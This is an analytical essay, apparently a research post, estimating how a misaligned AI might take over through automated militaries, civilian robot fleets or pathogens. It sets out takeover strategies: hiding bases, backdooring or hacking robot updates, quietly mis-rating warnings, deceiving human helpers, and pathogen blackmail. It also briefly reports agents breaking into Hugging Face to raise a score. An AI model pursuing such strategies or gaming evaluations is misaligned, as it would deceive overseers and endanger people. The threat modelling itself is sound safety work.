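In all of these sums, every route is a separate chance, as if an AI could try one after another. But it may get only one attempt, because a failure would alarm people, who might shut it down. If so, how it would choose among the routes, and whether it would try any, matters as much as the number of routes.

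### When an AI would try

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* sets out what would make a takeover attempt rational for an AI. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and must consider takeover among its options. It must also care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to help achieve them. For example, a plan that takes a month would not help an AI that has five minutes to fetch someone a coffee.

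Even then, the incentives have to favour trying. Carlsmith lists five factors:

- how satisfied the AI would be with its best option short of takeover
- how much it values the world it would control afterwards (its "ambition")
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (its "inhibition")
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes the result of failing

In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates the framework with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, and would then have to live on the run. The money would be useful to her, but whether she tries also depends on how much she wants it, likes her job, minds lying and stealing, and fears being caught.

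The classic arguments for AI risk, which Carlsmith associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, concern an AI that could win so easily, and in so many ways, that most of these factors stop mattering. It can ignore the consequences of failure because it will almost certainly succeed. Trained inhibitions against lying or killing hardly restrain it either, because it can look for a plan that avoids whatever it counts as lying or killing. A slight preference for being in charge is enough to motivate it. In Bostrom's example, an AI that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith finds the silliness of the example instructive because it shows how little Bostrom imagines the AI would risk or give up by taking over.

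Cotra raises the possibility that a company with exclusive access to a vast workforce of superintelligent AI could rapidly develop weapons that threaten the US military. A misaligned AI with the same abilities could presumably do so too, which would make military automation irrelevant to whether it could take over.

A weaker AI with only a few paths open to it faces real trade-offs. Let *B* be the value it places on its best option short of takeover, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *V* the value of a successful one after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the path. If it maximises expected value, it tries only when its chance of success is greater than

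(*B* − *F*) ÷ (*V* − *F*).

Suppose the AI values failure at 0, its best peaceful option at 30 and success at 100. It will then attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 30 percent. If its estimates match the earlier totals, it has a 23 percent chance with only civilian routes available, so it makes no attempt and the risk is zero. With an automated military to exploit, its chance is 38 percent and it makes the attempt. Automation has added 38 percentage points of risk, although it raised the AI's chance of success by only 15 points. If the AI valued its peaceful option at 60, it would make no attempt in either case and automation would add no risk.

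An AI's choice also depends on the type of takeover available to it. Carlsmith compares being handed a flourishing kingdom with being able to take it only by bombing it to rubble. An AI that needs power stations and chip factories afterwards might think a nuclear war too destructive to be worth winning, and prefer a slower route that leaves them intact. This counts against the military route, at least in its most violent forms.

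Military automation may still matter because it could weaken a model's inhibition against violence. Developers can train a civilian model to refuse to hurt people, but a model that directs weapons cannot have that refusal in any simple form. If an AI has few paths to power, blocking some of them through training is a realistic defence, and combat training could reopen one. Militaries would also train hard for obedience, because commanders want weapons that follow orders as given. It is unclear whether obedience would hold as well as a refusal to kill.

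Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that AI systems would want anything as extreme as permanent control over humanity. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness and the welfare of others matter too. An AI trained on a large part of human writing might also care about such things. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

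A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it would act, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get a better score. But cheating on a test is much less extreme than disempowering humanity, so the incident doesn't refute Thorstad's view. If Thorstad is right, the chance of takeover is low by every route, and automating the military adds little risk because the AI in charge of the weapons would not try to misuse them.

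A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* has the opposite doubt and thinks an AI capable enough to help people build safe superintelligence is unlikely to see helping as a better option than trying to take over. If so, the period in which trade-offs restrain AI would be short or never come. Carlsmith considers that period important because people could use the AI systems of the time to improve security and alignment research before stronger ones arrive. It is also when an automated military could most affect an AI's decision about whether to attempt a takeover.

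### What extra steps are worth

A writer for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, once had a strong impression that parts of the effective altruism community were sceptical about the importance of autonomous weapons, but had not seen their argument written out in any detail. The argument turns up mostly in informal exchanges.

In one such exchange online, a sceptic argued that military robots are no more dangerous than civilian ones, because civilian robots could get guns themselves. On this view, the danger arises when people build an AI that can plan and carry out the use of a warship for its own ends, and giving it the ship's guns in advance only removes "small roadbumps". The other side replied that the more work an AI has to do, the more obstacles it faces, and that a rogue nuclear submarine is a different problem from a rogue merchant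 vessel.

How much the obstacles lower an AI's chance of success depends on how capable it is. Suppose a civilian robot force must complete five extra steps, such as finding weapons, buying or stealing them, moving them, fitting them to the robots and practising unnoticed. An AI with a 99 percent chance at each step completes all five 95 percent of the time, so the sceptic is nearly right. At 80 percent per step, it completes them only 33 percent of the time, and having the weapons from the start would triple its chance of success. The steps are not independent, because an AI that evades the police once can probably do it again, so the true benefit of starting with weapons is smaller.

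The number of steps also depends on the weapon. A robot might pick up a rifle in an afternoon, but it will never get a submarine with a trained crew and nuclear missiles that way. Guns are among the few military weapons that civilians can easily obtain, so the gun example makes the sceptic's case look stronger than it is.

A more careful version of the sceptic's argument is that an AI would have to make its own chips to do without people after it won, and an AI that can run a chip industry can certainly make guns. This is persuasive if the AI becomes self-sufficient before it seizes power. But an AI that seized power first could force people to run the factories, and it might need guns long before it could make chips.

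Extra steps also take time and leave traces people can notice. But noticing helps only if someone can intervene, and stopping a large robot force would probably require an army.

### The army as a defender

In the model so far, armed forces are only something for an AI to capture. But a human-run force can also defend against a takeover, so an AI may have to defeat, deter or avoid it on any civilian route. Automating that force could therefore lower the civilian thresholds as well as the military one.

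This means automation can matter even in the case where it seemed to make no difference, in which the military threshold fell to 85 but pathogens remained the easiest route at 80. Suppose 25 of the 90 points that the robot route requires are for dealing with soldiers. If the army's own AI would stand aside, the robot threshold drops to 65. At 10 points a year, a takeover then becomes possible a year and a half earlier than through pathogens, without the AI having to fire a military weapon.

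The effect on the probabilities can be just as large. Suppose the original civilian chances of 10, 10 and 5 percent already account for a human-run force that stops half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Without that force, the chances become 20, 20 and 10 percent, and the total rises from 23 to 42 percent. This 19-point increase is larger than the 15 points from adding the military as a separate route. It is an upper limit under these assumptions, since the army's AI would have to stand aside every time. If the AI did so half the time, the total would be about 33 percent.

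An AI that handles military surveillance and orders could aid a takeover more easily by hindering the military's response than by attacking. It could rate a warning as low priority or send a unit to the wrong place. It would not need to control enough weapons to win a battle, and each failure would look like an ordinary mistake.

An estimate of a related risk shows how much a defender can matter. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. (The match with the invented total above is a coincidence.) Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which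 can see the danger and has the means to stop it. These are partly gut estimates, and they concern people seizing power with obedient AI. But a misaligned AI without control of the state would face the same obstacle, as long as the government's means of stopping it don't depend on that AI.

That would change if the armed forces came to rely on a single company's model, as Cotra fears. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability condition" for a broader situation, in which people keep their power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because active efforts to restrict those systems succeed. He thinks AI development is probably heading there anyway. Handing the army over to AI would remove one thing that might still help if both safeguards failed.

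An automated army can remain a useful defender, depending on what runs it. Carlsmith notes that if two companies train their models in very different ways, one company's model is more likely to stay aligned when the other's goes wrong. Systems that pursue only short-term aims, or that don't act as agents at all, could also help constrain more dangerous ones. For example, the simple guidance software in an interceptor missile does no planning that could lead it to let an attack through deliberately. Such automation might even raise the civilian thresholds, by giving people a stronger defence without waiting for a more capable and more dangerous AI. The defender is most at risk when a general-purpose model decides what counts as a threat and who responds, especially if the same model is behind the attack.

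How much protection human soldiers offer also depends on the AI's route to power. Soldiers can storm a robot factory or bomb a data centre. Against a virus, they can guard laboratories and enforce a quarantine, but they can't attack it directly. An AI that relied on persuasion could try to win over the soldiers themselves. Automating the army would therefore remove the most protection where the AI has to build or hold something large in the open.

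## Civilian robots and factories

A robot workforce is the clearest example of something large that an AI would have to build in the open. Robots could fight for the AI, so it would not have to capture an arsenal. They could also keep the electricity on, the chip factories running and supplies moving without human labour.

Fighting an army would take far fewer robots than replacing human labour. A fleet of 100 million robots would outnumber the roughly 2 million US troops by 50 to one, but the world has about 5 billion people of working age, or 50 for every robot. A robot that works through the night might replace several people, but an AI would still probably have enough robots to threaten an army well before it had enough to replace human workers.

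### Bases of their own

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity through their numbers. He bases this on a rough calculation for a human-level AI arriving around 2036. Training it would take 10³⁰ computing operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and could research ways to run more copies on each one.

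At first, people could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the AI copies to look for an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories and build robots or weapons. Human allies could buy the land and rent the servers in their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary business. The copies might also stay on a company's servers and fake signs of normal work.

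Karnofsky thinks defending such a base could be fairly simple if AI systems already operated many drones and other military equipment. Otherwise, the AI systems would have to keep the base secret, or gain enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Military automation would therefore make Karnofsky's scenario easier, but the scenario does not require it.

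Karnofsky assumes that the copies want to disempower people and will cooperate to do it, because the essay is about whether they could succeed. Its numbers also describe copies without bodies. Hundreds of millions of skilled workers who can only use the internet could do a great deal of research and trading, but they could not do physical work such as carrying steel beams.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin argues that an AI that wants to kill everyone and go on ruling the planet first needs robotic infrastructure that runs without people. An AI that did not mind dying too could kill everyone without robots, and one that was content to rule over living people could force them to do the physical work.

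Turchin expects robots to build more robots, with humanoids operating machinery designed for people rather than serving as weapons. Chip factories would be the main difficulty. The system would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, with much of it underground, and Turchin guesses that building it might take about a year. The essay gives little support for that guess, and the robot industry has never grown nearly that fast.

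An AI might manage with a cruder chip industry than today's. Manufacturers designed the current supply chain to make chips cheaply, and an AI without competitors could use simpler, slower machines in much larger numbers. But that would require enormous buildings, which would be even harder to hide.

### How many robots there are

Factories worldwide operated 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. Most industrial robots are arms fixed in place, so they would be nearly useless in a battle, but they already do some of the factory work an AI would need done afterward.

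Household robots are far more numerous but mostly small. Consumers bought almost 34.2 million in 2025, according to the same federation's figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Only about 7,000 humanoids taller than 140 centimetres were sold. Most humanoids still do specialised tasks and often need a person to control them remotely.

Other counts of humanoids are higher, partly because they include smaller models. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped (Fortune, 2026), and Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installed (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). Counterpoint's count for the first nine months of 2026 is more than 38,000 (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). A Chinese industry report counted over 40,000 from China alone in the first half of 2026 (Tao and Zhang, *China's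 H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and 2026 add up to about 54,000 humanoid robots, ignoring older robots and any that have broken down. That is one robot for about every 5,500 of Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies.

Few of these humanoids do the kind of work an AI would need. More than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Another 18 percent, or about 4,000 robots, went to manufacturing and warehouses.

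### From 54,000 to 100 million

A fleet of 100 million would be about 1,850 times the size of today's, which would take nearly 11 doublings (log₂(1,850) ≈ 10.9). The disagreement between the counts hardly affects this result, because a fleet twice as large today would need only one fewer doubling. How soon the fleet could reach 100 million depends much more on how long each doubling takes.

Counterpoint Research projects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, slightly more than triple the 2025 figure. If the fleet kept growing at that rate, it would double about every seven months. Forecasters expect growth to slow, however. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts more than 510,000 shipments a year by 2030. Reaching that level from 50,000 in 2026 would mean doubling about every 14 months.

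AI could change the pace by doing the engineering and management. If AI did all of this mental work, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year without any new physical technology, according to *The industrial explosion*. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* similarly estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. That estimate is based on input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other.

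Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, suggested to Rodriguez that the upper limit on growth is much higher. Grass doubles every few weeks using sunlight and a little water, so in principle a robot economy could too. The comparison shows that physics allows such growth, but a robot economy, unlike grass, needs chip factories, and it is unclear whether anyone could design machines that achieve it. Kokotajlo does not expect growth to start at that speed.

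| Assumed pace | Time per doubling | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at the 2026 rate | 7 months | about 7 years |
| Robots and factories copy themselves yearly | 1 year | about 11 years |
| Growth matches the forecast for 2030 | 14 months | about 13 years |
| Robots multiply about as fast as grass | 4 weeks | about 10 months |

In the first three rows, the fleet reaches 100 million robots in the 2030s. All three projections depend on growth continuing for years without a shortage of buyers, parts or factories. Omdia forecasts that annual shipments could pass 1 million by the early 2030s, but they would have to grow far beyond that, because building 100 million robots at a steady million a year would take a century.

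Denain and Rivière, in *How fast could robot production scale up*, point out that companies can copy software almost instantly but must build every robot from physical components in factories. Even if robots became as capable as manual workers overnight, production would take time to scale up. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that producing millions of robots would take years once a perfect humanoid exists. An AI could therefore become much more capable while its robot fleet remained small. Meanwhile, an automated military might offer it far more machines than the civilian economy could.

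### Turning a whole fleet at once

Once people have built a large fleet of civilian robots, an AI might take control of it quickly. Robot makers often stay connected to their machines after selling them so they can fix faults and add skills. If many robots run copies of the same model, one update can change how all of them behave, even if they have different owners.

The industry is also concentrated. AGIBOT and Unitree, two Chinese companies, made about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Their update systems could become single points of failure for the civilian fleet, much like the command nodes Torges worries about in an automated army.

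An AI could gain access to civilian robots by working for their manufacturer or hacking it. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could also work with people, some of them unaware of the plan, to manufacture robots with back doors that let the AI systems take control later.

Civilian robots may not be difficult to hack. In 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in several Unitree models that let someone nearby take full control of a robot wirelessly. An infected robot could then infect others within range. The range limits how fast such an attack could spread, and manufacturers can repair flaws once they know about them. But the remote connection used to send repairs could also be used to send harmful instructions.

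According to Turchin, an AI that wants to strike everywhere without warning has few alternatives to microscopic self-copying machines, but one is a world where every household owns a robot. The AI would not need to hide these robots, because people would have bought them for other reasons. Khursheed and Turner's argument about military automation has the same structure, except that a defence ministry buys the machines.

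A civilian fleet would be harder for an AI to take control of if its robots came from many manufacturers and ran different software. Owners could also switch robots off or stop charging them, and manufacturers could send a shutdown command. The AI would therefore have to block manufacturers' access to the robots first and take control of enough of them before the owners reacted.

### What civilian robots could do in a fight

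Today's 54,000 humanoid robots outnumber the 4,000 soldiers in five battalions by more than 13 to one, but robots built to dance or greet shoppers are no substitute for soldiers, and an AI could not easily train thousands of them to fight without anyone noticing. More capable household robots could injure people at home without using guns. Such attacks would terrorise a population, but they would do little against troops in armoured vehicles and would alert armies worldwide.

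Batteries are a further problem, since humanoids generally run for a few hours on a charge. If each robot ran for two hours and then charged for two, half the force would be out of action at any moment. The robots would also depend on an electricity grid that people could shut down. Seizing power stations would help, but then the robots would have to defend fixed sites that an army could find and surround.

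The force would also wear out. The robotics federation lists high maintenance costs among the obstacles to wider use of humanoids, and human mechanics would stop helping once the robots turned on people. If, to take an invented figure, 1 percent of the remaining robots broke down each day and nobody repaired them, half the force would be gone in 69 days, even without combat losses.

A robot uprising would therefore have to win quickly or hold factories that could make spare parts. An AI that expected a long war would need robots for industry as well as for fighting. Military robots would face many of the same problems, but they would come with spare parts and protected places to recharge, which gives a captured arsenal an advantage even over a larger civilian fleet.

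### Converting civilian industry

An AI could instead build purpose-made weapons, as in Karnofsky's scenario, but besides intelligence, it would need precision factories, raw materials, repeated tests and skills that engineers learn only by making things. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI can't replace every physical test with a simulation, because it may lack the data to make the simulation accurate.

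Fine hand movements have also been very hard for robots, so an AI might have to recruit many people to do the building, which would make secrecy harder. If the AI claimed its own territory to avoid interference, other countries could impose sanctions or a blockade.

These are strong objections to the claim that an AI could build an arsenal quickly and in secret. They are weaker if the AI copies existing designs, which need much less testing, or makes cheap drones instead of fighter jets and aircraft carriers. A very capable AI might also learn more from each experiment than human engineers do, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and machine tools to arrive.

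Countries at war have converted civilian industry to military production much faster than they normally develop weapons. American carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942 and made tanks, aircraft engines and bombers instead. In 1944, Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan reached a rate of about one B-24 bomber an hour, but this took three years from the start of construction, even with a wartime effort and an existing aircraft design.

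Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligent AI would do something similar. Cars and robots probably use many of the same types of materials and components, so the company could buy car factories or partner with their owners. The converted plants could make construction, mining and factory robots as well as humanoids, and those robots could help build more factories.

Kokotajlo also suggests that the company could at first make up for the shortage of capable robots by paying millions of people to do the work. AI would coach them through their phones, telling even unskilled workers where each part should go. *The industrial explosion* estimates that using human labour this way could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The AI would need capable robots only later, to stop depending on people.

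Converting factories would also shorten the time the robot fleet needs to grow. If converted factories produced 10 million robots before the fleet had to start reproducing itself, the fleet would need only 3.3 more doublings to reach 100 million. At one doubling a year, that would take just over three years instead of 11.

But during wartime conversion, the American government placed the orders, directed materials to the factories and protected them from attack. An AI that wanted to convert a country's car industry would need similar support, or at least permission. The historical comparison therefore rebuts the objection that large-scale production must take decades, but not the objection that people would see it happening. Someone would have to persuade the government that the robots were in its interest, which might not be hard if the robots were making the country rich.

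### Whether soldiers could stop it

People often know about an activity for years before they recognise it as a threat, but Karnofsky and Turchin differ on how much this delay would protect an AI. Turchin thinks people would see a conventional robot industry and attack it before it was complete. Karnofsky thinks the full danger could remain unclear even after people knew that AI systems were gathering resources and behaving badly. Governments might hesitate, giving the AI time to spread across several sites or move underground.

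Human-run forces have a large advantage if they act early. In one night, aircraft can destroy a chip factory that took years to build, and the robots inside could not defend it against bombs. Power stations and data centres are also hard to move. An industry that still depended on a few such sites could not survive a determined military campaign, even if it used millions of robots.

That advantage shrinks as the industry spreads. During the Second World War, German arms production kept rising until mid-1944 despite heavy Allied bombing, partly because manufacturers dispersed their factories. Modern weapons are far more accurate, but a robot economy could also rebuild faster. If robots could replace a destroyed factory in a month, an army would have to destroy each site repeatedly and find new ones as quickly as the robots built them.

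Political reluctance to attack the robots could protect them even longer than dispersal would. A government that bombed its own robot factories would destroy jobs, tax revenue and perhaps its defence supplies. A foreign government would risk war with the country that owned them. Officials would need strong evidence before ordering an attack, and a misaligned AI would try to avoid giving them any until the factories could survive one.

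An AI that was making a country rich could build its factories openly and soldiers would protect them, whereas an AI without allies in government would have to hide a huge construction project.

### Whether the robot economy could stay civilian

A country with a large robot economy would find it hard to keep that economy separate from its military. The skills and components used in a delivery drone or a construction robot are also useful for weapons, and a factory that can build one type of machine can often switch to another. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about the annual-doubling estimate, covers why physical output matters for hard power and why competition makes it hard for countries to hold back growth. A state that chose slower growth would risk falling behind a rival that could make many more weapons.

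Governments already treat robots as a strategic industry. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to its industrial system, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The stated aim is economic growth, so the plan is not evidence of a secret arms programme, but a rival would still have to consider what China's factories could make in a war. Kokotajlo expects whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligent AI to gain huge military and economic advantages.

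A robot boom would probably raise both *c*, the chance of takeover by civilian routes, and *h*, the chance that militaries automate enough to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boom has a 50% chance of happening. *c* is 0.6 and *h* is 0.9 if it does, and both are 0.1 if it doesn't. If *s*, the chance of success with captured weapons, is 0.5 in both cases, military automation adds about 11 percentage points to the risk of takeover on average. Using the average values of *c* and *h* would give 16 points, which is too high because militaries would automate most in the world where civilian robots had already made takeover easier.

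A government could still separate command of its forces from the factories that supply them. It could let AI run an automated car plant while people flew its bombers and guarded its ammunition, so that it could attack the plant if necessary. This separation would weaken over time. If AI-run factories made the bombers' spare parts, an AI could delay deliveries or introduce faults without interfering with the chain of command. The crews could then fight only until their existing stocks ran out.

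## Biological weapons

People who think military automation matters little usually point to biological weapons, because a pathogen doesn't require an army or a robot industry. It also spreads by itself. The world's humanoid robots would need about 11 doublings to reach 100 million, or 11 years at one doubling a year. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, infections in many countries doubled about every three days, and at that pace 11 doublings take roughly a month.

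Disease affects soldiers and civilians alike, and tanks, warships and 750 foreign bases do little to protect the people inside them from it. In March 2020 COVID-19 broke out on the US aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*. It infected about a quarter of the roughly 4,800 crew and killed one sailor, but kept the ship out of action for nearly two months. The Navy had other carriers, and it began to quarantine crews before they sailed. An AI trying to disable armed forces everywhere would have to infect most of them before they took similar precautions.

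An AI could use a pathogen to kill most people, or threaten to do so unless it is given power. Killing most people would remove those who might resist, but also those who keep the AI running. A threat would leave workers alive, but the AI would then have to keep them obedient.

### The RAND study

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of civilisation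 as extinction.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND team as saying they "cannot rule out the possibility" that AI could cause human extinction with pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an AI would have to reach them or kill them some other way. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

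They also concluded that to succeed in any of the scenarios, an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding its purpose, and keep running without human maintainers. For a pathogen, the physical work would require either human helpers or generally capable robots.

A pathogen that left millions alive would fail RAND's test, but the AI could still take over if the survivors could not dislodge it. If 99 percent of the 2 million US troops died, 20,000 would remain, scattered and without most of the civilians who supply their fuel and food. Takeover depends more on whether those 20,000 could still fight than on whether humanity could eventually repopulate the planet. But any plan that kills most of the workforce would require the AI to run without human maintainers, so that part of RAND's analysis is just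 as relevant to takeover.

### How much AI helps with biology

The best AI models already answer difficult biology questions better than most specialists. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61 percent on a virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, switched off some safeguards for the test and excluded questions the model refused. The model scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor but did worse on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change.

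AI also helps novices with computer-based biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs) with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, the LLM group was 4.16 times as accurate. It also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than with a novice. This matters for AI takeover because a misaligned AI would not need a novice to ask it the right questions.

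The benefit was much less clear in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, which spent eight weeks working without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus. One group could use the leading models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

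So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

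Bad advice from the models explains part of the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis of one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 21 percent. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate among those people was 41 percent. The other 27 might have failed at the bench even with good advice. But the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants, so a repeat trial could well find a larger benefit.

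Before these results, Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could already guide motivated users through developing a biological weapon. The trial doesn't refute this, because most beginners' failure over eight weeks is weak evidence of what a determined group with some experience could do.

AI companies distinguish between helping someone make a known weapon and helping develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above the threshold for the first, which means it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the second threshold, which it would meet if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons.

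Its successor, Mythos 5.2, speeds up expert research considerably, but the results aren't very practical. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial with a 16-hour limit, in which graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hasn't reached the second threshold but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have met it.

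OpenAI's assessment of its own models shows a similar gap between computer skills and biology. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its top level of concern, for cybersecurity but only "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI also had two experts in pandemic science question a version without safeguards. Turner quotes their verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats (*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

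Physical work remains a separate problem. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found scientists use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory. Choosing what to do next is difficult for AI even when someone else does the manual work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The best agents met about 41 percent of the grading criteria.

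Tests of AI doing laboratory work alone are still artificial. Turner describes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to manage several weeks of harmless experiments without human direction. The work took place entirely in a simulated facility with advanced equipment, and OpenAI had not decided what result would be worrying. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which agents interpret experimental data but do not perform the experiments.

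None of this research covers a whole weapons project. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. Most of the studies also measure what people can do with AI's help, which is relevant to terrorism, but in a takeover the AI would direct the project. It could run many copies of itself and pay experienced staff instead of coaching beginners, but it would have to deceive or recruit everyone who might work out the project's purpose. Nobody has measured whether an AI could direct such a project, so we can infer little from the results about when AI will reach the capability threshold for this route.

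### An AI that still needs people

An AI that killed most people in 2026 would probably destroy itself. RAND researchers expect that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" as its operators died. Power stations need staff, repairs and often regular fuel deliveries, and a data centre's emergency generators usually have enough fuel for only a few days. Today's humanoid robots are too few and too limited to replace those workers.

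The AI could prepare a refuge with its own solar panels, batteries and spare parts. If a hypothetical 10 percent of its remaining chips failed each year, half would be left after about six and a half years. But within that time, a small number of robots would have to rebuild the mines, refineries and factories needed to make new chips.

One reply to the objection that the AI would depend on human workers is that it would build robots first. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AI releases a pathogen only once robots can replace those workers. This answers the objection, but the AI still has to build a robot economy, which is slow and visible, and the pathogen replaces only the fighting at the end.

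In the earlier example with invented capability scores, the pathogen route opened at 80, persuasion at 85 and an automated military at 60. If an AI needs people to run the economy until it scores 95, the pathogen route doesn't open until 95. Persuasion then becomes the easiest civilian route, and military automation brings the danger forward by 25 points instead of 20. The pathogen route is therefore a weaker argument that military automation is irrelevant if the AI depends on people.

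Another reply is that the AI could vaccinate a group of human allies, who would keep essential services going until robots were ready to take over. A few dozen people might maintain a data centre and its power supply, but the chipmaker TSMC alone employs more than 80,000. A large conspiracy would also be hard to hide. If 1,000 people knew the plan and each had a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance of it staying secret would be 37 percent. With 10,000 people, it would be close to zero.

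The AI could hide the plan from most of its allies, but they would soon learn that nearly everyone else had died. Because these allies would also run the power supply, the AI would have to either trust them not to switch it off or keep threatening them.

Some armed forces would probably survive the first wave of infection. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles spend months at sea with little outside contact, so their crews could stay healthy while a disease spread on land. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. A surviving crew could therefore have working weapons and lawful orders.

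A crew would still have to know whom to attack. The disease itself would not show who made it, so the crew might blame a rival country and start a nuclear war while the AI's data centres kept running. Even a crew that knew an AI was responsible would need the locations of those data centres, and its food would eventually run out.

### Ruling by threat

Threats can defeat a country while killing far fewer people than extermination would. On 14 May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing around 1,000 people in a country of about 9 million. Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next, and the Dutch commander surrendered the same day with much of the army intact. An AI using a pathogen for blackmail would likewise not need to kill most people, and it would keep the workforce it depended on.

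However, the German army was already in the Netherlands and could occupy it. An AI without troops would rely on the threatened government to carry out its orders, and a takeover would require that government and its successors to obey permanently.

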